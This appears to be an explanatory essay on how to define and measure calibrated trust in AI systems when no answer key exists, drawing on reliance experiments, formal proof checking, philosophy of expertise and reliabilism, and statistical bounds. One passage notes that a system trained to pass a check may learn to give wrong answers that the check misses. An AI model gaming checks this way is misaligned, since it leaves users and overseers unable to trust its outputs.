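# How to define calibrated trust in AI when no one can check the answers

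## What calibrated trust means and why its usual measures need an answer key

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Engineers who studied autopilots and control rooms gave the idea its present form, and researchers who study how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) now treat it as a standard goal. To measure calibration, researchers compare a person's confidence in the system with how often the system was right. This requires an answer key, a set of correct answers against which to mark the outputs. Much of what people now ask AI systems for has no such key. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give career guidance, relationship advice and emotional support as examples. A scientist who asks for an analysis that nobody has done before also has no answer key.

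### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a person's degree of confidence that an output is right or fit for use. Reliance means acting on the output, however confident the person is in it. Reliability is the share of a system's outputs, on a stated set of tasks, that are right.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers Lee and See that treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person's trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), gives the opposite case of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice available. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, by Mehrotra,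 Degachi and colleagues (2023), describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in it but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and their examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They call trust that falls short of capability distrust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

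Lee and See put all this in words. If confidence runs from 0 to 1, the usual way to write it down is the condition that statisticians apply to probability forecasts:

P(correct | confidence c) = c

A person's trust is calibrated when, among all the outputs they give confidence c, the share that are right equals c. Suppose a user gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 40 others a confidence of 0.65. Calibration requires 54 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 to be right. If only 42 of the 60 are right, the true rate is 0.7, and the user overtrusts the system on those answers.

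A person can meet this condition without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 meets it, because 80 of them (54 + 26) are correct. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. The condition also applies only to groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide which answers to pool, and a person who is well calibrated over a large pool may be badly calibrated on the kind of task at hand.

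### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments in this field track reliance, because a researcher can see whether a participant took the AI's advice. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis from Microsoft, gives the common definition that reliance is appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

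Schemmer and colleagues saw a flaw in simply counting these cases. A participant who accepts correct advice may have judged it well, or may have held the same view already. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer and the advice agree. So Schemmer and colleagues have participants answer alone, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They keep only the cases of disagreement and compute two ratios:

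- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

For example, suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. By a simple count, the user accepted 95 percent of the right answers (76 of 80) and rejected 40 percent of the wrong ones (8 of 20).

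To calculate the ratios, the researcher also needs the user's own first answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the user had already reached the system's answer on 60 of the items the system got right and 10 of those it got wrong. They disagreed on the other 30. In 20 of these the system was right, and the user switched 16 times, so relative AI reliance is 0.8. In the other 10 the user was right and kept their answer 8 times, so relative self-reliance is also 0.8. The user resists wrong advice fairly well when it contradicts their first answer. They reject only 40 percent of wrong advice overall because 10 of the 12 wrong answers they accepted were mistakes they had already made alone.

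Now take away the answer key. A log of the session still shows 88 acceptances, and 18 switches in 30 disagreements. It no longer shows which of them were good ideas, and the 88 fits very different users:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 76 | 12 | 88 | 40% |
| A user who accepts every right answer | 80 | 8 | 88 | 60% |
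| A user who accepts every wrong answer | 68 | 20 | 88 | 0% |

The log alone doesn't rule out that all 88 accepted answers were wrong. Even if we learned from an outside source that exactly 80 of all the answers were right, anywhere from 68 to 80 of the accepted ones could have been right.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows where an answer key usually comes from. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that was right 86 percent of the time. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier's output. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from about 30 to 39 percent, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged, at 72 and 69 percent. On their own, the participants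 were right about 55 percent of the time, a little better than chance, so they could not reliably check the advice. The researchers could check it because crowd workers had written the fake reviews to order. They also used the key to choose the 16 reviews each person saw, eight of which the classifier had gotten wrong.

Work in this area still depends on an answer key. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing ways to score reliance, all of which start by coding the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer as correct or incorrect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why this coding matters. Adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers split the trials by whether the advice was correct, they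 found that explanations made people follow right and wrong advice more or less alike, and they warn against reading the gain as an improved ability to tell the two apart.

One proposal seems to do without the key. Passi and colleagues describe a distinction by Fok and Weld between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by its strategy. If a person is right 60 percent of the time on some task and the system 99.999 percent, then an unsure person who follows the system acts sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the system errs. Grading by strategy does remove the need to mark the answer in hand. But the 99.999 percent has to come from earlier answers that somebody marked, and the person has to suppose that today's question resembles them. (Trust that rests on what makes a system reliable goes by the name of warranted trust, and it need not coincide with trust that turns out well.)

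### Ways in which an output can be uncheckable

Passi and colleagues note that nearly all studies of appropriate reliance assume that a key exists and that each output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. The assumptions can fail in quite different ways:

- Only an expert can check the output. A patient cannot mark a diagnosis that a specialist could. The key exists, in someone else's hands.
- Checking costs too much. Generative systems turn out drafts and code in volume, and Passi and colleagues report that users often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead of reviewing the content. An engineer could read all of the code, but then the system has saved her little.
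- The answer comes later. Nobody can mark a forecast until the date arrives, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging advice by what has happened days or weeks afterwards.
- People can check only part of it. A reader can look up every quotation in a literature review and still not know whether the review leaves out the most important paper.
- No one can check it by any known means. An economist may ask what inflation would have been had a central bank left interest rates alone. No record exists to compare with the answer.

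Other questions may have no right answer at all, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) argues about personal and moral advice. The calibration condition then fails before checking even becomes a problem, because "correct" has no settled meaning and the left-hand side of the equation is undefined. Trust can only concern whether the advice is fit for some purpose, which someone has to specify.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers a mathematical way to separate these questions from the rest. For an input X and target output Y, the ceiling on a system's reliability is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, the input removes all the uncertainty, so the ceiling is 1. For medical diagnosis the ceiling is below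 1, but more tests could in principle raise it to 1. For creative writing and open-ended advice, no extra information could do so, because the quality of an output depends partly on taste or culture. Majumdar calls these three groups fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable.

The labels suggest slightly more than the mathematics supports. They record whether a right answer is determined, but a determined answer can still be one that nobody is able to find. For example, the statement of an open problem in mathematics fixes whether the answer is yes or no, but there may be no known way to check a bare "yes" from an AI system.

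### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof gives a reader more to check than a bare "yes" does. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem settles a question open since the late 1970s. It says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

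Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Where the proof came from, how well it is written and how long it is don't affect whether it passes. Someone who cannot follow any of the argument can run the check and learn as much from the result as an expert would.

Users still have to trust the checker, meaning the kernel and the machine it runs on, though a cautious user can reduce that worry by running a second, independently written checker on the same file. They also have to trust that the formal statement matches what people meant. Somebody had to define "permanent" and "number of operations" in Lean, and if the definition of a computation accidentally ruled out reusing an intermediate result, the kernel would accept a proof of a weaker theorem under the famous name. To catch that slip, a person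 who knows the field has to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the file adds no axioms of its own. This is far less work than following the proof, but a machine cannot do all of it, because only people can say what they meant.

For most requests, no one can write such a statement. There is no formal definition of a sound career move or a research plan that will succeed.

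### Two earlier versions of the problem

Software testers faced this problem decades ago. A tester normally needs an oracle, some means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if working out the right output is too hard in practice. Many such programs exist because people wrote them to find answers they did not have. One partial remedy Weyuker discussed is to have another team write a second program to the same specification, then compare the results.

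Weyuker also observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the cosine function as an example. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. An output of 0.3 passes this check but may still be wrong. Failing such a check is a definite reason to lower trust, while passing it raises trust by an amount that depends on how many wrong answers the check would have caught.

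The philosopher Alvin Goldman came at the problem from the side of the person who needs advice. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the matter directly. Five kinds of evidence are open to such a person:

- the arguments that each expert gives for one view and against the other
- the agreement of further experts with one side
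- the opinion of people qualified to judge expertise, including the degrees and other credentials they award
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

Each has a fairly obvious counterpart for AI systems, from debates between models to scores on tasks with known answers.

Goldman regards an expert's track record as perhaps the novice's best evidence, but he raises the objection that a novice who cannot judge an expert's claims today would seem equally unable to judge the expert's past claims. He answers that a claim a novice cannot assess when it is made may become easy to check later. For example, when an astronomer predicts that the sun will go dark over a certain town on a certain day, a novice cannot assess the prediction at the time, but anyone in the town can look up on the day itself. A run of such successes gives the novice reason to credit the astronomer on matters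 that never become easy to check.

Some doubt that this kind of evidence helps the novice much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* concedes that novices cannot hope to settle the dispute themselves, because they lack the experts' training, but argues that philosophers should give up on the problem as Goldman set it. The doubt has some merit, since a person who cannot follow the dispute may also misread the credentials or mistake a slick rebuttal for a good one. The eclipse is the easiest case because anyone can check the prediction by looking up.

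### Three questions for any definition

Any account of calibrated trust without an answer key puts something in the key's place, and three questions help to find out what.

1. What must be checkable, by whom and when? For the eclipse, it is the state of the sky, by anyone in the town, on the day. For the Lean proof, it is each logical step, by a machine, at once, together with the meaning of the statement, by someone who knows the field.

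2. What is the bridging assumption, and can anyone test it? A bridging assumption is the claim that links what people checked to the outputs they did not check. The novice assumes that skill at predicting eclipses carries over to the astronomer's other claims. More predictions that come due would test part of this. Claims that never come due would leave the rest untested.

3. Does the definition survive a system that is more capable than the checker, or one that its developers trained against the check? Ibrahim and colleagues point out that errors become harder to detect as AI systems improve, because the outputs grow more convincing. Training can make matters worse. If developers reward a system for passing a check, they favour whatever passes, and a wrong answer that the check misses earns the same reward as a right one.

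## Warranted trust and outcome-calibrated trust

Definitions of calibrated trust differ on whether a person's reason for trusting a system matters. Trust is outcome-calibrated if the answers a person trusts turn out to be right as often as the person expects, even if the reason for the trust has nothing to do with how good the system is. Warranted trust must also be based on whatever makes the system reliable, and change when that changes.

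Most measures in use grade outcomes. The usual one counts the correct outputs people accept and the incorrect ones they reject, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies it to AI tools for lawyers. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that sociologists judge trust between people in much the same way, considering it justified if the trusted person did not betray it. One reason is that ability and good intentions don't guarantee a result, since someone who sincerely promises to help may catch a cold on the day.

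Jacovi and colleagues reject this approach for AI, arguing that an AI system has no intentions of its own and that its capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities is doubtful for uncheckable tasks, where nobody can measure the capability.

### A polished interface

Suppose a user asks a system 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether chemical compounds are toxic. The user gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 because the interface looks polished, and the system happens to be right 800 times. The user's trust is calibrated, but it isn't warranted, because it depends on the interface's appearance instead of the system's accuracy. If an engineer then replaces the model with one that is right only half the time and leaves the interface unchanged, the user's confidence will stay at 0.8 and will no longer be calibrated.

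Another user also starts at 0.8, but has sent 500 of the compounds to a laboratory and found that the system was correct on 400 of them. After the change, the laboratory tests show more errors, and this user's confidence falls accordingly. Before the change, the two users have the same confidence, and the answers they trust are right equally often.

Warranted trust can still lead to a bad outcome. Before the change, the system tells the laboratory user that a compound is safe. The user acts on the answer, and the compound turns out to be toxic. Judged by its outcome, this is overreliance. But the user's trust was warranted, because one answer in five was expected to be wrong and the user had no sign that this was one of them. The level of warranted trust can also be wrong for a while. On the day after the change, the laboratory has not yet returned any new results, so the user is still warranted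 in trusting the system at 0.8.

| | Confidence matches reliability | Confidence is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Trust responds to reliability | Laboratory user before the change | Laboratory user on the day after the change |
| Trust does not respond to reliability | Interface user before the change | Interface user after the change |

### Trust that trustworthiness causes

Jacovi and colleagues use the interface example, without the numbers, to introduce their definition. They note that good interfaces and accurate models often go together because a large budget pays for both. But the interface does not make the model accurate, so trust that comes from the interface is unwarranted.

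Their definition starts from a contract, a stated property that the system should maintain in a given context, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that property. A person trusts the system if they believe it can do this and accept some risk by depending on it. The trust is warranted if the system's capability causes it, so that changing the capability would change the trust.

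When users can't check a whole task, it helps to specify the contract they are trusting the AI to fulfil, because they may be able to check a narrower contract than the one they care about. For example, a reader who cannot judge a literature review as a whole can still check that its quotations are genuine, and so have warranted trust in the system on that contract. Trusting that the review is sound involves a different contract and needs its own grounds.

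Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system reasons and finds that this matches their own idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. A user who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a field cannot gain intrinsic trust there, however simple the system is. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from the system's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. For AI, the evidence may be an expert's opinion, data from actual use or results on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues say that extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, which must resemble the cases the user will face later. That resemblance is a bridging assumption, and someone usually has to mark the test answers as well.

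Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring the user's trust, changing how trustworthy the system actually is, and measuring the trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it is warranted.

An experimenter can run this test without an answer key by making the system worse through a known operation. For yes-or-no questions, one such operation is to reverse a random fraction q of the answers. If the system was right with probability p, it is now right with probability

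p − q(2p − 1)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 this gives 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The experimenter doesn't need to know which answers were right.

The result shows whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it started at the right level. Suppose a user's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the answers become coin tosses. The 0.5 is correct, because the operation sets the answers' reliability at 0.5. The 0.8 could still be wrong, because the user's confidence might have fallen the same way whether the original system was right 60 percent of the time or 99 percent. The operation also makes the system worse only if p was above 0.5, which the experimenter has to assume.

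Users can also pass the test for a poor reason. If the experimenter swaps in a smaller model that writes clumsier prose, trust may fall because of the prose. If the experimenter reverses an answer but leaves its explanation alone, users can detect the change from the contradiction. A convincing test would need to make the answers worse without changing their style.

### The best response to the available signals

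*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This information, called the signal, consists of the question, the user's own first answer and the system's advice. The ideal decision-maker knows the joint distribution of signals and correct answers, so for any signal they know how likely the system and the user each are to be right, and they follow whichever is more likely to be right. Their average score is the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always following the system or always following the user, whichever is higher.

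Take again the user who disagreed with a system on 30 of 100 two-option questions. The system was right in 20 of the disagreements and the user in 10, and both had been right on 60 other questions. Always following the system gives 80 correct answers, which is the baseline. Now suppose the questions come in two types:

| Type of question | Disagreements | System right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
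| A | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the system on type A and the user on type B, and gets 60 + 17 + 9 = 86 answers correct. The actual user chose the right answer in 24 of the 30 disagreements, and so got 84 correct.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the system. The level is 18 out of 30 for both the ideal decision-maker and the actual user, so the user relied on the system the right amount, but sometimes on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance discrimination loss and express it as a share of the ideal decision-maker's gain over the baseline. Here that share is (86 − 84)/(86 − 80), or a third. Reliance loss, the drop from following the system too often or too seldom overall, is zero here.

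Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People who had the advice did better than people or the system alone, but fell well short of the benchmark. They followed the advice somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. A more accurate figure for the system's overall reliability would help such users little.

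Even the ideal decision-maker gets 4 of the 30 disagreements wrong, without having made a mistake. Its trust is warranted because it makes the best use of the evidence, whatever the result in a single case. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust differently.

Without an answer key, the two right-hand columns of the table are blank. The log still shows 18 disagreements on type A and 12 on type B, but we can't tell from it whether to side with the system on either type. Users could supply their own estimates in place of the missing figures, but the benchmark would then test only whether people act on what they believe. The interface user, who rates the system at 0.8, would pass by following every answer, as long as they rate their own judgement lower.

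### A reliable way of assessing the system

Reliabilism is the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies it to a user's credence, or degree of confidence, that a system is trustworthy. Suppose a company installs copies of a diagnostic system in many hospitals and sets a minimum standard. At any time t, each copy has some chance r(t) of meeting the standard. A credence c is vindicated if it equals r(t). It is justified if it comes from a reliable process of assessment, one that tends to give credences close to the true chance:

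|c − r(t)| ≤ ε

where ε is the error one is willing to allow. A physician who guesses 0.9 when the chance is 0.9 has a vindicated credence, but not a justified one. A physician who reaches 0.9 by checking images, explanations and audit certificates may have both.

Ferrario's definition is less strict than the causal definition of Jacovi and colleagues. In a market where large budgets buy both good design and accurate models, someone who judged quality by the interface would be roughly right about most systems. Ferrario's definition could count this habit as a reliable process. The causal definition would not count the resulting trust as warranted, because the interface does nothing to make a model accurate. The habit would mislead users if a company put a good interface on a poor model.

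Ferrario's definition also needs r(t), which Ferrario treats as generally unknown and mainly of theoretical use. For experiments, Ferrario suggests estimating it from a system's history of malfunctions, retraining and measured performance. On a task that nobody can check, that history lacks measured performance, the most important of the three.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 to justify belief in systems whose workings nobody can follow. As Schmidt and Blatt (2026) restate it in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, therefore looks for the justification outside the algorithm instead of in its functions and variables. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general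 already adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, which would help explain why they use systems they cannot see into.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable, and these do not all survive the loss of an answer key:

- Verification and validation. Engineers can verify that a program does what its designers specified. To validate it, they have to compare its results with the world.
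- Robustness analysis. Researchers can vary the inputs and assumptions and see whether the result holds. This needs no key, but a biased system may give the same wrong answer every time.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use. Somebody has to have established which uses succeeded.
- Expert knowledge. This helps only if the experts have some way of knowing.

In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario also warns that the account may be circular. If a result is trustworthy because the system is reliable, and the system is reliable because it tends to give trustworthy results, the account needs an independent definition of trustworthiness.

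Schmidt and Blatt object that reliability is a property of the whole process that produces a person's belief, not just the computer's part. If a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", for example, an inexperienced operator may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output is then part of an unreliable process in the first case and a reliable one in the second. Schmidt and Blatt also note that the theory sets no threshold for how often a process must be right, and argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes. Because most users cannot assess these things, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. That would help users who lack expert knowledge, but the difficulty remains when the certifiers have no correct answers either.

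Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that one can judge a system's reliability without considering its internal features, and raises the opacity of its errors as a separate challenge. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree, and would give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main components and design choices, because an assessor needs some idea of where errors could come from.

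### Grounds that a user can inspect

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They set three conditions: the system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest the basis of its output, and treat users as people whose own knowledge counts. All three are necessary, and doing well on one cannot make up for falling short on another.

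The requirement about inspecting and contesting, which Karnatak and colleagues call epistemic access, is the most relevant to uncheckable answers. Users must be able to verify that the evidence supports the claim, see why the system selected that evidence, and challenge or correct the output. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate this with Magesh and colleagues' evaluation of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. A lawyer can quickly discover that a cited case doesn't exist, but it takes longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the claim. The lawyer has to read the case, decide whether the passage is part of the ruling or only a remark, and find out whether it is still good law.

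Epistemic access does not require anyone to know the right answer in advance, so it can be more useful than a measure of accuracy when there is no answer key. But it does not replace accuracy. Karnatak and colleagues presuppose that the system is accurate and add their conditions to that requirement.

Being able to contest a reason is also different from being able to check it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) calls a reason legible if someone can read it, contestable if it comes with what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system does. Lumbroso illustrates the difference with one case from personal experience, in which AI systems built a mobile app for Lumbroso, who knew its purpose but not the programming language or the platform. Lumbroso could verify reasons about the app's purpose by trying it, but could only read and question the reasons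 behind the code.

Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice come with a statement of what would have reversed it. Suppose an AI system merging two versions of a program reports that it kept the newer one because the older one still called a function that no longer exists. A reviewer can look for the function. An invented reason may fail that check, while "I kept the newer version" leaves the reviewer with nothing to check. For a larger claim, a reviewer can check parts of the argument this way, but a sufficiently capable system could give reasons that pass every check and still reach a wrong conclusion.

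Inspection can also mislead. Karnatak and colleagues call it misinformed deference when users attend carefully to a citation or confidence score that is a poor guide to whether the output is right. Such users make more effort than the interface user, but their trust may be no better warranted.

### Advice as one reason or as a replacement

Warranted trust doesn't settle what users should do when their opinion conflicts with the system's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some domain. According to the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if an adviser is right more often than you are, mixing in your opinion will only make you wrong more often.

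Lange rejects this view. A strong record can make a system seem infallible, so that users assume it has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal when a human expert is out of their depth. And a doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis gives up their own reasoning without getting any in return. Under Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, users add the output to their own reasons and give it heavy weight.

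Suppose a system says that a claim is true, and a user who is right 70 percent of the time thinks it is false. Assume that their errors are independent and that the claim was initially as likely to be true as false. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, a preemptionist user ends with a confidence of 0.95. A user who combines the evidence multiplies the system's odds of 19 to 1 by their own odds of 3 to 7 and gets about 8 to 1, a confidence of 0.89. Both accept the claim. If the system is right only 60 percent of the time, combining the evidence gives a confidence of 0.39, and the user should reject the claim. The system's reliability matters more in this example than the choice of view, but it is unknown without an answer key.

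In practice, Lange's rule is to defer to such a system by default, and to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Where none of these conditions applies, the result looks much like preemptionism. Users can apply some of the conditions without an answer key. For instance, they can notice that another authority disagrees, although they need some record to know that this authority is comparably reliable. The validated-domain condition requires that someone has graded answers in the domain and that users can tell where it ends.

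### Which cases count as similar

Suppose an AI system recommends a safe dose for a combination of drugs that no patient has ever taken. A user wants to know how far to trust the answer and finds the following record of earlier answers, with invented numbers:

| Earlier answers | Number marked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All medical questions | 10,000 | 92% |
| Questions about doses | 800 | 85% |
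| Doses for combinations of drugs | 60 | 70% |
| Combinations that include one of these drugs | 4 | 50% |
| This combination | 0 | unknown |

Each figure is accurate for its group. A user whose confidence in every answer matched the group's figure would be calibrated on that group, so the calibration condition alone does not determine whether confidence in the new answer should be 0.92 or 0.7. This is the reference-class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here would probably be the 60 answers about combinations. But one could also have narrowed the record by the patient's age, the length of the answer or whether the system cited a clinical trial, and got a different figure. Somebody needs marked answers to learn which of these features predict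 errors.

An accuracy rate measured over too wide a class of cases can hide where a model is useful. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but more often right about some groups of people than others. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the model is right about 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. A loan officer who knows only the overall rate should ignore the model, but one who knows the rate for each group can follow it for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones.

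Reliabilists face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem. One can describe the process behind any belief more or less narrowly, and each description has its own success rate. Ferrario assumes that we can meaningfully group AI systems into kinds by their intended function, and leaves the precise definition open.

Guo and colleagues find the rational benchmark hard to calculate when the signal includes a text, such as a hotel review, because no two signals are alike. Treating each signal as its own class makes the benchmark too high, since the ideal decision-maker then knows every answer in advance. Grouping similar signals into clusters makes it too low, because it discards information. They therefore use the two results as upper and lower bounds. To choose the number of clusters, they check how well the groupings carry over to data they had set aside, which also requires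 correct answers.

The same choice decides how Lange's rule applies. The user should defer if the validated domain is "medical questions", which includes the new dose, but hold back if it is "combinations that patients have taken", which does not. The narrow domain excludes every unprecedented answer, so the rule never permits deference where advice from a more capable system might be most useful. With the wide domain, the user has to assume that whatever makes the case new does not also make the system more likely to err. If it does, the figure from the wider class is too high, and the earlier answers may not show by how much.

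## Estimating reliability from the tasks that can be checked

Most people who trust an AI system on questions they cannot check have seen it do well on questions they can. Under one definition that formalizes this habit, trust in an unchecked output is calibrated if it equals the system's measured reliability on checkable tasks, adjusted for how those tasks differ from the unchecked ones.

### What the checked outputs show on their own

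Suppose a company has 1,000 outputs from an AI system. Its staff can check 300 of them, and 285 of those are right, or 95 percent. The reliability of the whole batch is

P(right) = P(right | checked) × P(checked) + P(right | unchecked) × P(unchecked)

The staff know every term except P(right | unchecked), which could be anything from 0 to 1. If all 700 unchecked outputs are wrong, 285 of the 1,000 outputs are right, and if all 700 are right, 985 are. Without further assumptions, overall reliability could be anywhere from 28.5 to 98.5 percent.

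The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such worst-case bounds in 1989. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of the range equals the share of cases that nobody observed, here 70 percentage points, and that more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Checking 300,000 of a million outputs would make the 95 percent estimate almost exact but leave the range just as wide. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a related calculation for surveys in 1954, later thought the results too large to be useful. Manski's answer is that a narrower range requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusions less credible.

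### Reweighting the checked outputs

The usual assumption is that checked and unchecked outputs of the same type are equally reliable. Let x stand for the features that the staff know for every output, such as its subject and length. The reliability of the unchecked outputs is an average over types:

P(right | unchecked) = Σₓ P(right | x, unchecked) × P(x | unchecked)

The staff can count how many unchecked outputs belong to each type, which gives the second factor. They cannot observe the first, so they replace it with the rate for checked outputs of the same type:

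P(right | unchecked) = Σₓ P(right | x, checked) × P(x | unchecked)

This amounts to giving each checked output the weight w(x) = P(x | unchecked) / P(x | checked) and taking the weighted average. Suppose the company's outputs come in two types:

| Type | Checked | Right among the checked | Unchecked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 250 | 245 (98%) | 200 | 0.34 |
| Complex | 50 | 40 (80%) | 500 | 4.29 |

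The estimate for the unchecked outputs is (200 × 0.98 + 500 × 0.80) / 700, or 85 percent. A user who was 95 percent confident in them would overtrust the system, because most of the checked outputs were routine and most of the unchecked ones are complex. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is wider than you would expect from a sample of 300, because the estimate depends mainly on the 50 checked outputs that were complex.

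For each type of output, accuracy on the checked outputs can be used as the estimate for the unchecked ones if two conditions hold. The first, the bridging assumption, is that among outputs with the same known features, correctness does not depend on whether an output can be checked. The second is overlap, which means that every type found among the unchecked outputs also occurs among the checked ones.

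When overlap fails for some types, one can apply the worst-case bounds to those types alone. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does this to estimate how well a new method of matching reviewers to papers would work, filling in the lowest and then the highest possible score for the pairings with no data. If 100 of the company's complex outputs concern a kind of product that never appears in the checked outputs, the estimate for the 700 becomes a range from 74 to 88 percent.

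The two conditions are hard to meet together, because recording more features makes it more plausible that outputs of the same type are equally reliable but leaves fewer checked outputs of each type. In the earlier drug-dose example, the narrowest type was the new combination itself, which had no marked answers.

The data also can't show whether the first condition holds. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that accuracy on an unmarked set is impossible to determine without assumptions about how it differs from the marked one, even for someone who knows everything about the marked set and all the unmarked inputs. For example, suppose a filter flags every message that contains a link. Among the marked messages, half are fraudulent, and links appear in 90 percent of the fraudulent ones and 30 percent of the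 honest ones, so the filter is right 80 percent of the time. Among the unmarked messages, 84 percent contain a link. Two explanations fit these figures equally well, and they imply different accuracies. If messages with links are as likely to be fraudulent as before, and so are messages without links, the filter is now right 77 percent of the time. If instead fraud has become more common, while fraudulent and honest messages each contain links as often as before, the filter is right 88 percent of the time.

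### Random audits

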